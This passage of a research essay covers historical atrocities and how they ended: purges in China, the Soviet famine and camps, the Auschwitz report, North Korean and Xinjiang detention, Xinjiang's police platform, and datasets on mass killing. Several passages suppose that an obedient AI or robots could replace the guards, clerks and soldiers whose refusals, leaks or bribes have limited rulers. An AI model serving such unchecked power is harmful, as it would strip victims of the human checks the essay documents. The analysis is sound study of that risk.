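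Walder replies that families with these labels lived all over China, but massacres of them were rare outside Guangxi. Popular hatred therefore can't be the whole explanation. The disagreement matters because replacing soldiers with machines would not give a ruler control over villagers who killed on their own initiative, unless he told the machines to stop them.

Beijing acted on reports of a plot that local leaders had made up, much as it had acted on false harvest reports in 1958. A truthful AI would have told Beijing that the plot was invented, though Beijing might still have ordered the army to crush the April 22 faction for refusing to give up.

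Walder's national finding holds even without Guangxi's massacres. The region's annals reported 52,159 deaths. If we assume that the authorities caused all of these and exclude them, the authorities still caused about 63% of the remaining deaths linked to events.

### Mao's death and the arrests of October 1976

The last large wave of killing in Walder's data came in early 1970, during a campaign called "One Strike, Three Anti". Mao lived for another six years. As in the Great Terror and the famine after the Great Leap Forward, the worst of the killing ended while the ruler who started it was still in power. The annals' figures show when the purges subsided but not why. Unger describes the years from late 1968 until Mao's death as a time of repressive order.

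Mao died on 9 September 1976, and two groups at the top of the party competed to succeed him. *“Smashing the Gang of Four” Revisited* identifies one group as Mao's widow, Jiang Qing, and her allies Wang Hongwen, Zhang Chunqiao and Yao Wenyuan. All four had gained power through the Cultural Revolution, and their opponents called them the Gang of Four. The paper lists their rivals as Hua Guofeng, the premier; Ye Jianying, a senior army marshal; and Wang Dongxing, who commanded the leaders' bodyguards. Scharping (2001) describes the group that brought down the Gang of Four as a coalition of army and party veterans.

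On 6 October Hua invited the three men of the Gang to an evening meeting in Zhongnanhai, the leaders' compound in Beijing. According to the 8964 Museum, an online museum about the Tiananmen protests of 1989, Hua, Ye and Wang Dongxing arrived first. As each man came in, they read out the decision against him and had him taken away. Jiang Qing's arrest the same day completed the coup.

The plotters already had the guards on their side, so they didn't need to fight. If machines had guarded Zhongnanhai, the winner would have been whoever Mao had told them to obey after his death.

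## Testimony and leaks: what exposure of hidden atrocities changed

Historians gained access to Stalin's police files and China's county histories only after the worst killing was over. While an atrocity is happening, people abroad have to rely on survivors, defectors and leaked documents. This evidence can help historians later and lead other countries to put pressure on the government responsible. It can also stop the harm, but there are very few cases where anyone can show that it did, the clearest being Hungary in 1944.

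### A famine that other reporters denied

In March 1933 Gareth Jones, a Welsh journalist, walked through villages in the Soviet Black Earth region, which the government had closed to foreign correspondents. In *There is No Bread*, the press release he issued in Berlin on 29 March, he wrote that people everywhere told him they were dying. When a Communist on a train told him there was no famine, Jones threw a crust of bread into a spittoon, and a peasant fished it out and ate it.

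History Matters' *Mr. Jones* notes that Malcolm Muggeridge had also described the famine, in three reports that the *Manchester Guardian* printed in the previous few days. But on 31 March Walter Duranty of the *New York Times* answered that Russians were hungry, not starving. Spartacus Educational's *Gareth Jones* quotes Eugene Lyons, another American correspondent in Moscow, who later admitted that he and his colleagues had used "roundabout phrases that damned Jones a liar". They needed the Soviet censors' goodwill to report on a major upcoming trial.

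Jones replied that he had visited more than twenty villages, but readers could not check this while the government kept reporters out. Deaths in Ukraine peaked around June, so foreign grain could still have saved many people. The Soviet government denied the famine and did not ask for grain. In November the United States opened diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union. Jones left historians a good eyewitness account, but there is no sign that he changed anything for the people he had met.

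### The Auschwitz report and the halt in Hungary

Rudolf Vrba and Alfred Wetzler, two Slovak Jews, escaped from Auschwitz in April 1944 with help from the camp's underground. According to Yad Vashem's *Auschwitz Protocols*, they reached Slovakia and told the Jewish Council how the camp worked and how many Jews the Germans had killed. Council members questioned the two men separately and compared the transports they remembered with the council's deportation lists. This was an unusually good check, because the council knew which trains had left and the escapees had seen them arrive.

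Their report was ready by the end of April, and the deportation of Hungary's Jews began on 15 May. Vrba later accused Jewish leaders of distributing the report too slowly. Lernen aus der Geschichte's *Who Informed Whom in the Outside World of the Horrors of Auschwitz?* explains that historians have argued over who received it and when, partly because this bears on what the Hungarian government knew before it helped with the deportations. *Vrba and Hungary* finds evidence that a copy reached the Czechoslovak embassy in Switzerland on 10 June, along with an account by a Polish prisoner who had escaped the previous November. By early July, German and Hungarian officials had deported about 437,000 Jews, most of whom the Germans murdered at Auschwitz.

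Swiss newspapers publicized the report's contents in late June. The Pope, President Roosevelt and the King of Sweden appealed to Miklós Horthy, Hungary's head of state. A separate network inside Hungary had translated the report and got a copy to Horthy. Baron, a historian of the report, argues that these two efforts developed independently and converged in Budapest in early July. Horthy then stopped the deportations before they reached the roughly 200,000 Jews in Budapest.

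Horthy had reasons to act besides the report. Hungarian Review's *19 March 1944* links his recovery of nerve in June to both the report and the Allied landing in France. American aircraft bombed Budapest on 2 July. Germany was losing the war, and Horthy could expect the winners to hold him responsible for what he had allowed. Nobody can say how much the report would have achieved without the Allied armies.

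Exposure worked in Hungary because the information reached Horthy, who could stop the trains and had a strong reason to. The killing was Hitler's policy, but the Germans had only a small deportation staff in Hungary and relied on Hungarian gendarmes and railwaymen. When Horthy withdrew the gendarmes, the Germans could not easily replace them. If machines had been rounding people up on German orders, Horthy's change of mind would have made little difference. The Germans overthrew Horthy in October and installed Hungarian fascists, who killed many thousands more, but over 100,000 of Budapest's Jews survived the war.

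### A libel trial in Paris

Victor Kravchenko, a Soviet official, defected in 1944 while working in Washington. His memoir, *I Chose Freedom*, described the famine, the purges and the camps. The French Communist weekly *Les Lettres françaises* responded by calling him a drunkard, an embezzler, a traitor and an American agent, according to The Spectator (1949). Kravchenko sued for libel.

At the trial in early 1949, each side could question the other's witnesses, whereas Jones had never been able to question the Moscow correspondents. The defence brought in a Soviet general, Kravchenko's former superior, who called Kravchenko a common criminal. The Militant's *Stalin’s Crimes Bared at Paris Kravchenko Trial* (1949) describes the testimony of Margarete Buber-Neumann, the widow of a German Communist leader, as the most important. She had been a prisoner in a Soviet camp until the NKVD handed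 her over to the Gestapo, which sent her to a Nazi camp.

Kravchenko won his libel case on 4 April. He had asked for about £9,400 and got £150, as Chronicle (Levin)'s *Awarded £150 for Libel* (1949) reported. He won again on appeal, but Marxistarkiv's *Om Kravtjenko* says the judges cut the damages to three francs because the publicity had sold so many copies of his book. The French writer David Rousset then won a second libel case over the camps against the same weekly. *Paris Letter* (1950) predicted that these trials would drive away more Communist sympathisers.

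All this mattered to French politics, but Stalin did not need public approval in France to run the camps, which held more people in 1950 than when Kravchenko's book came out.

### Khrushchev's speech and Solzhenitsyn's book

The most damaging exposure of Stalin came from his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, who condemned Stalin's crimes, especially those against other Communists, at a closed session of the party congress on 25 February 1956. Foreign governments did not expect the speech. The National Archives' *Khrushchev's Secret Speech, 1956* (2020) quotes American guidance from two weeks earlier that the congress would "probably not bring any surprises".

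Moscow sent copies of Khrushchev's secret speech to Communist leaders in eastern Europe and forbade them to make more, but the ban failed in Poland. *Khrushchev's Secret Speech 70 Years Later* (Kramer, 2026) describes workers gathering to hear summaries on Western radio, which persuaded Polish party leaders to distribute the speech themselves. They authorised about 3,000 extra copies, and a reform-minded Warsaw official had another 15,000 to 20,000 printed without authorisation. By April, copies were reportedly on sale at a Warsaw market.

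A party secretary lent one copy of Khrushchev's speech to her boyfriend, a journalist, who took it to the Israeli embassy. It reached Israeli intelligence on 13 April and the head of the CIA four days later, according to WordDisk's *Secret speech*. The CIA concluded that the text was genuine and gave it to the *New York Times*, which printed it on 5 June, fourteen weeks after Khrushchev spoke. Khrushchev doesn't seem to have minded. In The Christian Science Monitor's *The speech that started the Soviet Union's decline*, a correspondent recalls him saying he had always known it would come out.

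The speech set off serious unrest in Poland and helped bring about the Hungarian uprising that autumn, which Soviet troops crushed. It also led to further releases from the camps, though Stalin's heirs had begun emptying them three years earlier.

*The Gulag Archipelago*, by the former prisoner Alexander Solzhenitsyn, took much longer to come out. He worked on it from 1958 to 1968. After he published a short novel about a camp in 1962, other former prisoners sent him their stories. Voci libere in URSS, an Italian guide to banned Soviet writing, counts 227 witnesses, whom he thanked without naming. He held the finished book back for years to protect people who were still alive.

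In August 1973 the KGB interrogated Elizaveta Voronyanskaya, one of Solzhenitsyn's helpers, for five days until she told them where a copy of *The Gulag Archipelago* was. She killed herself soon afterwards. Solzhenitsyn explained in a statement, reproduced in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Solzhenitsyn Deported*, that he then had no reason to delay publication. A Paris publisher released the book that December, and the Soviet government expelled him in February 1974. People still smuggled copies into the country, and in 1978 a court sentenced a man to ten years for translating the book into Lithuanian, according to Dawn.

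*The Gulag Archipelago* changed what millions of readers thought of the Soviet Union, but it appeared two decades after Stalin's death. Its witnesses could describe hunger, interrogations and transport trains, and the archives later confirmed much of what they said, but their testimony could not establish how many people had died. Solzhenitsyn instead quoted an émigré statistician's estimate that about 66 million people were lost between 1917 and 1959, a figure that included children who were never born.

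### When a witness gets it wrong

Shin Dong-hyuk was for a time the best-known survivor of North Korea's camps. According to *Escape from Camp 14* (2012), a bestseller about him by the journalist Blaine Harden, Shin was born in a camp and did not leave it until he escaped in 2005. Shin said that at 13 he reported that his mother and brother were planning to escape, and that guards tortured him and made him watch both executions.

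In January 2015 Shin admitted that parts of his account were untrue. He had spent much of his childhood in a neighbouring, less severe camp, and the executions had happened there. He had escaped twice before, and the torture had happened when he was 20. North Korea had already released a video in which his father called him a liar, and it now demanded that the United Nations withdraw its criticism.

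Shin had testified to a UN commission of inquiry, which reported in February 2014. Its three members could not enter North Korea. They heard more than 80 witnesses at public hearings and interviewed about 240 others in private, including former guards and officials. They judged how credible each person was, compared the accounts, and used satellite images to check where the camps were. Their standard of proof was "reasonable grounds", which is lower than a criminal court's.

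These checks failed to catch Shin's errors, but they kept the commission's main findings about the camps from depending on him. Many people who had never met him described the same forced labour, hunger and punishment of whole families. Comparing witnesses is less reliable when they have read the same books or know what interviewers hope to hear. Both are risks among North Korean refugees in Seoul, a small community whose members journalists sometimes pay. Their agreement on general conditions is still much stronger evidence than any one dramatic story.

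In December 2014 the inquiry led the UN General Assembly to urge the Security Council to consider referring the case to the International Criminal Court. China and Russia opposed this, the Council never referred the case, and the camps still exist.

### The leaks from Xinjiang

Four collections of leaked files did most to show how China ran its internment camps in Xinjiang. Zenz (2022), in *The Xinjiang Police Files*, lists them along with several others:

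| Leak | Published | Contents | Who got it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang Papers | November 2019 | 403 pages, including secret speeches by Xi Jinping | An insider, through intermediaries |
| China Cables | November 2019 | A manual for running the camps, and four surveillance bulletins | A source in Xinjiang, through a Uyghur in exile |
| Karakax List | February 2020 | Reasons for interning 311 people from one county | The same source and exile |
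| Xinjiang Police Files | 2022 | Police orders, speeches and over 5,000 photographs | A hacker |

The exile was Asiye Abdulahad, who lives in the Netherlands. In *Witness Statement*, Abdulahad (2022) told the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London, that a go-between sent her the files on 23 June 2019 after getting no response from other people. She put one page on Twitter that day. Two researchers asked her to take it down until they could check it, and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published the China Cables five months later. Meanwhile, an old friend of her ex-husband invited him to Dubai. Chinese security agents drove him into the desert, told him nobody would find his body there for decades, and gave him a USB stick to plug into her computer.

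Journalists checked the China Cables partly by relying on people with first-hand knowledge. According to ICIJ's *Read the China Cables Documents*, two people who knew the signature of Zhu Hailun, Xinjiang's security chief, recognised it on the manual in the Cables. Former detainees also confirmed what the manual described. The Karakax List had no signature or stamp, so Zenz (2020), in *The Karakax List*, matched 337 of the people named in it with other records, including a leaked database from a surveillance company. CNN separately confirmed the details of eight families.

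The Police Files unexpectedly supported the earlier leaks, because the hacked files included a complete copy of a document from the Xinjiang Papers. Zenz also compared identity numbers across the files and checked the camps' locations against satellite images. The agreement between files that came from different people is better evidence than the number of photographs. Zenz told DW that so many photographs would be very hard to fake, but image generators can now produce convincing faces in any number.

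Beijing answered each leak differently. The Chinese embassy in London called the China Cables "pure fabrication", according to ICIJ's *About the China Cables investigation*. The Foreign Ministry did not deny that the Xinjiang Papers were real, but complained that the *New York Times* had taken them out of context, according to The China Project's *Rare leaked documents detail China’s abuse of Muslims in Xinjiang*. Karakax officials said that many people on the Karakax List had never been in a centre. State media then tried to discredit the list by filming a man named on it, but he helped to confirm it by saying that he had been in a centre and disputing only the listed reason.

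### Did the leaks close the camps?

On 9 December 2019, two weeks after ICIJ published the Cables, Xinjiang's governor announced that everyone in the centres had "graduated". The researcher Švec, whose work ICIJ summarises, concludes that the leaks and foreign sanctions pushed Beijing to wind down the camps. If so, Xinjiang would be a second case in which exposure reduced the harm.

It is doubtful that the leaks led China to shrink the camps, because those in Karakax county were shrinking months before any of the leaks came out. Zenz's satellite images of three camps there show that workers removed the watchtowers and high fences between January and June 2019. By the time the Karakax List left China, around June, officials had already approved the release of almost three-quarters of the 311 people on it. Foreign pressure may still have played a part, because survivors and researchers had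 been describing the camps since 2018. Amnesty International's *The process of being released from an internment camp* suggests that this pressure may explain some releases, and finds that ethnic Kazakhs, particularly those with ties to Kazakhstan, got out in large numbers.

It is also unclear how much better off many detainees were. In The Irish Times' *Xinjiang latest detention camps close but oppression continues*, the anthropologist Darren Byler said that the leaks prompted the official statements, but that many people went from the camps to prisons or to factories they could not leave. Amnesty International's *The debate around the evolution of the internment camp system* cites satellite research showing that China built or expanded at least 61 detention sites in the year from July 2019. The government may have continued much of the detention after giving up the camps that embarrassed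 it.

The leaks changed how Xinjiang officials handled their files. *China Tightens Up on Info After Xinjiang Leaks* (Associated Press, 2019) reports that they burned paper forms, moved camp records to computers without an internet connection, and arrested government workers while looking for the source. Some of the orders came in October, before newspapers had published the leaks. *‘Absolutely No Mercy’* (Ramzy and Buckley, 2019) quotes the leaked papers, in which Xi told officials in 2014 not to be afraid if "hostile forces whine".

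### The people who let the information out

Almost all of this information came out because someone with access to it decided to tell. Vrba and Wetzler knew how many transports had arrived because both had worked as prisoner clerks for the SS. The Polish secretary handled party documents as part of her job. Their motives varied. Liushkov, the police chief who fled to Manchuria, wanted to save himself, while the source of the Xinjiang Papers hoped to stop Xi and other leaders from escaping blame.

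The Police Files are the exception, because the hacker broke in from outside without an official's help. A ruler who replaced clerks and guards with an obedient AI would have far fewer people who could leak. The records would still be stored on computers, but a capable AI would probably defend them much better than the two county police forces did. Survivors could still talk if they got out, and satellites could still photograph the buildings. But in Karakax, satellite images showed fences and watchtowers, and only the leaked list showed that officials had interned people for growing a beard or applying for a passport they never used.

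## Detention that has not ended: North Korea and Xinjiang under digital surveillance

The Great Leap famine, the Great Terror and the Cultural Revolution all ended, but detention in North Korea and Xinjiang continues. Someone who studied only atrocities that ended might conclude that something always stops them. North Korea has run detention camps since 1947, more than three times as long as Stalin ran the Gulag. In Xinjiang, the government closed most of its camps years ago, but many of the people courts sentenced in 2017 and 2018 are still in prison.

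### How many people North Korea holds

The first North Korean camps held mostly landlords, religious figures and people accused of helping the Japanese. *North Korea's Political Prison Facilities*, a South Korean state research institute's report by Kim, Lee and colleagues, explains that the political camps became firmly established after 1956, when Kim Il Sung accused rivals in his party of plotting against him. People can now be sent to one for criticising his grandson Kim Jong Un, distributing Bibles or phoning South Korea. One hotel worker was sent to a camp for failing to report a small tip from a foreign guest.

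Four camps for political prisoners still operate in North Korea. Three are large fenced areas with villages, mines and orchards, and the fourth, Camp 25, is a prison. Outsiders can't count the prisoners, so Kim and colleagues measured their housing on satellite images. Camp 14, the largest, has 141,600 square metres of housing. Assuming 20 square metres per household and four or five people in each, they estimated that it holds 28,320 to 35,400 prisoners. Their estimate for all four camps was 54,000 to 66,000.

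This method measures housing, so it would miss any extra crowding. It probably gives too high a figure for Camp 18, where released prisoners and ordinary residents live among the inmates. The institute's 2013 estimate of 80,000 to 120,000 used a cruder method, so the drop from that figure doesn't show how many people got out. The government did close Camp 15, at Yodok, around 2019. Kim and colleagues think international pressure was the likely reason. They presume that many prisoners went free, but nobody outside the country knows how many.

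Other estimates are higher. HRNK, an American human rights group that also uses satellite images, has put the number at 120,000 or more. Daily NK (2025), a news site in Seoul, quotes an unnamed source who counted 192,000 prisoners in six camps, including 33,600 at Yodok. The 192,000 figure deserves little weight, because satellite images from December 2024 show ordinary farmhouses where prisoners' villages at Yodok used to be.

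*Situation of human rights in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2025), a review by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), describes forced labour, starvation and summary executions in the camps. Most prisoners are there for life. The government still imprisons relatives of the accused, though apparently less often than it used to, and there are some reports that it has released prisoners' children and grandchildren. The evidence is thin, because satellites can't show how guards treat prisoners and very few prisoners have escaped. Kim and colleagues interviewed four from Camp 18, which is less strict than the other village camps, and none from inside Camp 25.

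Even a fairly small camp system can cause enormous suffering if it lasts. If North Korea's camps have held an average of 80,000 people since 1956, prisoners have spent 5.6 million person-years in them. That is about a sixth of the Gulag's total, in a country with roughly a tenth of the Soviet Union's population.

### Why famine and two successions did not end the camps

In 1997, during North Korea's famine, a panel of American officials and outside experts predicted that the regime would collapse within five years. Byman and Lind (2010), in *Pyongyang's Survival Strategy*, explain why it survived. Kim Jong Il, who had succeeded his father in 1994, needed the support of only 200 to 5,000 generals, party leaders and officials. He kept them loyal with cars, imported goods and good jobs. Residents of the capital sometimes got double the rations of people in the provinces, and hunger fell hardest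 on families the state classed as disloyal. From the late 1990s, foreign governments gave him more than $6 billion in aid, partly because they were worried about his nuclear weapons.

Ordinary North Koreans had little chance to organise. Byman and Lind describe overlapping networks of informers and a policy of punishing up to three generations of a family for one person's disloyalty. That policy might deter even people willing to risk their own lives, because it also endangered their children.

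A change of leader emptied the Soviet camps, and Caplan thought that such changes had softened totalitarian regimes more generally. North Korea has changed leaders twice, and its camps survived both successions. Kim Jong Un took over smoothly when his father died in December 2011, although Byman and Lind had thought in 2010 that the regime had not prepared properly for the next succession. *Evidence from North Korea*, an article on party careers, infers that his father had been building up party elites to support him. From 2013 Kim Jong Un purged the government and the army.

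Hereditary rule probably made reform harder in North Korea. Khrushchev could blame the camps on Stalin and still claim to represent the party. Kim Jong Un's claim to rule rests on being the son and grandson of the men who built the camps, so condemning them would undermine his position.

### Surveillance and bribes

North Korea still relies mainly on people to watch its population. 38 North's *Digital Surveillance in North Korea* (2024), which draws on interviews with 40 escapees and a survey of 100 people still in the country, cites estimates that as many as one in 20 North Koreans, or about 1.3 million people, helps with this surveillance. Many of them are poor and take bribes, which leaves some room for smuggling, illegal trade and foreign films.

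Bribery therefore constrains the regime, although it helps the poor least. Almost all the former senior officials OHCHR interviewed said taking bribes was unavoidable. OHCHR warns that reducing corruption would leave people with even fewer ways to travel, find work or avoid harsh treatment.

The government is trying to close this gap. It uses facial recognition, is building a database of citizens' faces and fingerprints, and has put cameras along the northern border. 38 North found that the government also watches the security services, apparently to make bribes harder to take. OHCHR reports that people could once pay to escape punishment for watching foreign films, but that this has become harder because surveillance is better and the government is more determined. At least six laws since 2015 have extended the death penalty, and the authorities have executed people for distributing foreign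 media.

It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the technology. Kim Jong Un passed harsher laws and sealed the border during the same years, and he might have punished more people even without cameras. Poor electricity supply and weak networks also limit what the state can do with its equipment.

Surveillance may have protected some prisoners. Former detainees told OHCHR that guards in ordinary detention centres had become slightly less violent, and that the authorities had installed cameras, introduced a complaints procedure and required senior officials to inspect the centres. The cameras may not have caused the improvement, and food and medical care did not get better. But a ruler who wanted guards to stop beating prisoners could monitor the guards with the same equipment that catches them taking bribes.

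### Xinjiang's camps and prisons

Most estimates of the peak number of people in Xinjiang's camps are around one million, and some reach 1.8 million. The evidence for them is weaker than their frequent repetition suggests. In 2018 Chinese Human Rights Defenders, a network of activists, asked eight Uyghurs how many people officials had taken from their villages and scaled up the answers. Zenz started from a leaked table that listed about 890,000 detainees in 68 counties and added an estimate for the missing counties. The two methods gave similar results, which is somewhat reassuring, but no outsider has checked the table against the camps' own registers.

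The estimate for prisons is better supported. *Life after prison?* (Xinjiang Victims Database, 2026) estimates that around half a million people have been sentenced in the campaign that began in 2017. The estimate relies on official court statistics, the size of the region's nearly 60 prisons, and known imprisonment rates in particular places. The average sentence among the victims the database has documented is close to ten years, so a typical sentence from 2017 or 2018 will end in 2027 or 2028.

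The government wound down most of the camps in 2019. The database has records of more than 1,000 people who got out of the camps, but no record of mass pardons for those in prison. It also lists 50 people whom officials sent to a camp at the end of a prison term or soon afterwards. Police in Urumqi collected one man, Rustem Dadihan, on the day his sentence ended in February 2019 and took him straight to a camp.

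Officials have also moved large numbers of rural people into factory and farm jobs, sometimes far from home. They say these labour transfers reduce poverty. Their count of about three million transfers a year can include the same person more than once. Some people surely want the wages, but a villager who could be interned for seeming uncooperative cannot easily refuse.

China's government says that the camps taught Mandarin, law and job skills to people influenced by extremism, and that this stopped terrorism. The attacks it cites were real, including one in May 2014 that killed dozens of people at a market in Urumqi. But the threat of terrorism can't explain why the Karakax List gives beards and passport applications as reasons for detaining people.

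The UN human rights office published an assessment of Xinjiang on 31 August 2022, drawing on interviews with 40 people as well as Chinese laws and documents. It concluded that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity and found signs of coercion in the labour transfers. China rejected the assessment as disinformation. That October the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating it.

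By 2026 the database had documented 177 people who died while serving prison sentences after 2017, many of them elderly. Human Rights Watch's *Reported Death of Uyghur Woman Detained Since Age 14* (2026) describes the more recent case of Rahile, a 23-year-old who reportedly died while serving a 12-year sentence. The real number of deaths must be higher, since families often can't find out or are afraid to tell anyone abroad.

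Neglect may be a large part of the danger. Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *Swept Under the Rug* (2026) examined more than 200 cases of torture in detention across China between 2016 and 2025. The most common complaint, in 35% of the cases involving prisoners of conscience, was inadequate medical care. Sixteen of those prisoners apparently died as a result.

### How the police platform picked people

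Police in Xinjiang used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to decide whom to investigate. In early 2018 Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that connected officials to it, and a security company in Berlin helped to take the app apart. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes what they learned. The process worked roughly like this:

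1. The platform collected data from facial-recognition cameras, checkpoints, bank records and devices that detect nearby phones. Officials visited homes and typed in more, such as a family's religious habits and its relatives abroad.
2. Software looked for anything the authorities considered suspicious. It might flag a household that used too much electricity, a phone that went offline, or a driver who was not the car's registered owner.
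3. The app sent the case to a local official as a task.
4. The official found the person, asked questions and often searched their phone. The app listed 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp.
5. The official reported back, and the authorities decided whether to leave the person alone, keep watching them or detain them.

Human Rights Watch could study the app but not the central computers, so it had to infer some of the rules from the app's forms and tasks. Many of the rules were very simple. For example, a database and one line of code can check whether a driver owns the car, without anything most people would now call AI.

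The platform could still produce suspects quickly. According to one of the leaked China Cables, it flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and put another 706 in criminal detention.

All this took many people. Zenz counted advertisements for about 100,000 security jobs in Xinjiang in the year to mid-2017. Officials had to make the home visits, search the phones and take people away. The app also scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, which suggests the government didn't fully trust them. An official who felt sorry for a family could still write a kinder report, but his superiors could see if he kept falling behind.

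### Facial recognition and protest

The best statistical evidence on whether such tools work covers China as a whole. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines records of unrest with government contracts for facial recognition. According to ScienceBlog, it uses 9,267 incidents between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news reports, and almost 3 million contracts from 2013 to 2019.

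Beraja and colleagues found that local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest in their area, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. Protests often die down anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison could easily mislead. They therefore used the weather, because people protest more on pleasant days and the weather doesn't depend on what the police have bought. Good weather increased unrest less in places that had already bought more of the technology.

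This is fairly good evidence that facial recognition helped to prevent protest. But the measure of unrest comes from news reports, so it might also fall if local officials became better at keeping protests out of the news. And fewer protests could mean the police arrested the organisers or people stayed at home out of fear. The study doesn't measure how much suffering either involved.

### What a more capable system would change

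Xinjiang's government interned perhaps a million people without needing an advanced AI. It could tolerate crude rules and a huge number of mistakes because it was willing to detain so many. If it had only wanted to find people planning violence, a more accurate system might have let it detain fewer people. But the same system could also have found everyone who had ever prayed in private or watched a banned video.

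Present tools mostly help to find suspects, while officials still search homes, make arrests and guard prisoners. An obedient superintelligence with enough robots could do those jobs too, which would be the larger change. We can't learn from studies of cameras how a population would respond to that, because every government so far has needed many of its own people to police the rest.

A ruler might not need to develop a surveillance system himself. Kim Tong-Hyung reports in *North Korea is buying Chinese surveillance cameras* that North Korea combines imported Chinese equipment with its own software. North Korea is getting these tools despite being one of the poorest and most isolated countries in the world.

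## Comparisons across countries: how mass killing ends and the part of foreign defeat

A ruler whose own soldiers never disobeyed could still lose a war, so how often foreign armies have stopped mass killing matters here. Researchers who have compared dozens of cases since 1945 find that foreign armies seldom stop it. The Allied victory in 1945 ended the Holocaust, but no foreign army invaded Stalin's Soviet Union or Mao's China to save the people dying there, and none has tried to close the camps in North Korea or Xinjiang.

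### What the datasets count

Mass killing means the deliberate killing of a large number of civilians, and each dataset has its own threshold. Jay Ulfelder and Benjamin Valentino's data start in 1945 and include any episode in which a state deliberately killed at least 1,000 civilians from a particular group. Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues object in *Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset* (2020) that these data combine separate campaigns. For example, Iran is listed as one episode from 1979 to 2010, although its government's drive to wipe out political opponents ended in 1988.

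Butcher and colleagues count episodes with as few as 25 deaths in a year, but the killers must intend to destroy a political, ethnic or religious group or make its members fear for the group's survival. Their dataset has 201 episodes between 1946 and 2017, including killings by rebels and militias as well as governments. An episode ends when deaths fall below 25 a year. A later version of the dataset runs to 2022, according to Australian National University's *About the Targeted Mass Killing dataset*.

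Researchers have used both datasets mainly to study and forecast outbreaks of mass killing. Forecasting is hard because many countries stay at high risk for years without one. According to *PITF triggers report* (2016), written for a research group that the US government funds, forecasting models miss few mass killings but raise many false alarms.

Bridget Conley and Chad Hazlett built a dataset on how mass killings end, which World Peace Foundation's *New Dataset and Typology* summarises. The dataset contains 43 cases since 1945 in which at least 50,000 civilians died. Under the coding rules in Tufts University's *Introducing the case studies*, a case starts in the first year with more than 5,000 civilian deaths and ends with the last such year, if two quieter years follow.

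### How the killing ended

In 16 of the 43 cases, or 37%, the killers stopped because they had achieved their aims, often by destroying a group they saw as a threat. Another 16 ended in what Conley and Hazlett call a strategic shift. The killers stayed in power and kept their goals but pursued them by other means, because mass killing had become too great a burden, was not working, or had lost support inside the regime. The other 11, or 26%, ended with the killers' defeat.

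So in about three-quarters of the cases nobody defeated the killers. Stalin also halted the Great Terror in 1938 without being defeated, though that is too early for the dataset.

*When states go bad* (Bellamy 2015) surveyed mass killing by states since 1945 and found that around half the cases ended only when the killers decided to stop, usually because they had achieved their goals. This share is higher than Conley and Hazlett's 37%, but lower than their figure would be if strategic shifts also counted as decisions to stop. The two studies use different sets of cases, so neither percentage is exact.

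Bellamy and the World Peace Foundation agree much more closely about foreign armies. Bellamy calls foreign armed intervention extremely rare, and the Foundation reports that domestic forces inflicted most of the defeats. Foreign armies therefore probably ended no more than five or six of the 43 cases.

It is harder to say how often a change of leader ended the killing. Conley and Hazlett record changes of leader separately from their three types of ending, so the percentages above don't show this. SSRC's *Genocide and the canon of historical tragedy*, an essay from an American social science council, describes 19 endings, most from the twentieth century. In eight of these, the killers had mostly done what they set out to do, and in three, a foreign army won. The Soviet Union is the only case in which the essay credits a ruler's death with ending the killing for good. The summaries are very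 short, and the essay offers them as a challenge to experts.

In recent decades, mass atrocities have more often ended because the killers changed strategy, and less often because they achieved their aims. World Peace Foundation's *How Mass Atrocities End*, which summarises a book of case studies edited by Conley (then Conley-Zilkic), links this change partly to international mediation, peacekeeping and greater concern for human rights. But the book finds that domestic politics usually decides when the killing stops. In Guatemala, the army killed Maya villagers on a huge scale from 1981 to 1983 and stopped once it controlled the countryside. The peace agreement of the 1990s protected the army's gains and left the Maya as marginal as before.

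### Why the coding matters

Conley and Hazlett name nine cases that other researchers might reasonably code differently. Moving four of them from one type to another would change the shares by about nine percentage points.

Tufts University codes China's Cultural Revolution as having ended as planned, in 1969. But Walder's county data show another wave of killing in early 1970, and it isn't obvious whether Mao's plan had succeeded or that of the local authorities who did most of the killing.

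The rules can also record an ending when the danger to people is about to increase. Tufts University's *Cambodia* codes the killing during the American bombing and the civil war as ending in a strategic shift. The civil war ended in April 1975, when the Khmer Rouge, a Communist movement, captured the capital and began killing far more people. Tufts University's *Burundi* codes a set of reprisal killings as having ended as planned, although the country also changed its leader and moderates inside the regime had some influence.

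Bosnia could fit all three types. By 1995 the Bosnian Serbs had lost land to the Bosnian and Croatian armies, NATO had bombed them, and their patron in Belgrade, Slobodan Milosevic, had fallen out with them. American diplomats used this opportunity to negotiate a settlement. The Serbs could accept it partly because it let them keep the main gains of their ethnic cleansing, so they seem to have largely succeeded despite being defeated.

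The death threshold for including a case matters most when judging how often foreign rescue works. Conley and Hazlett found that no neutral foreign force had ever ended a mass killing with at least 50,000 deaths. But a massacre that outsiders stop before it reaches 50,000 deaths never enters their dataset. Butcher and colleagues, whose much lower threshold captures such cases, think this may have happened in East Timor in 1999, where Australia threatened to intervene and then sent troops with Indonesia's permission, and in South Sudan in 2013, where UN forces were present. Foreign rescue may therefore work more often than the record of the worst atrocities suggests, at least against governments that are weak or will accept foreign troops.

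The number of cases can depend on which death toll one accepts. *Mass Atrocities and Armed Conflict* (Bellamy 2011) gives a range of 30,000 to 150,000 for the killing in 1962 of Algerians who had sided with France, so whether this case meets a threshold of 50,000 deaths depends on the estimate used.

Conley and Hazlett's dataset, like the others, counts only deaths, so on the deaths known so far Xinjiang would never have entered it.

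### Four regimes that lost to foreign armies

Foreign armies ended the killing in Nazi Germany, in what is now Bangladesh, in Cambodia and in Idi Amin's Uganda:

| Killers | How long the killing lasted | Deaths | How long the victor's campaign took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi Germany | 1939–1945 | About 6 million Jews and millions of others | Over five years |
| Pakistan's army in East Pakistan | Almost nine months in 1971 | Up to 500,000; some estimates reach 3 million | 13 days |
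| Khmer Rouge | April 1975 to January 1979 | About 1.7 million | About two weeks |
| Idi Amin | 1971 to April 1979 | About 300,000 | About five months |

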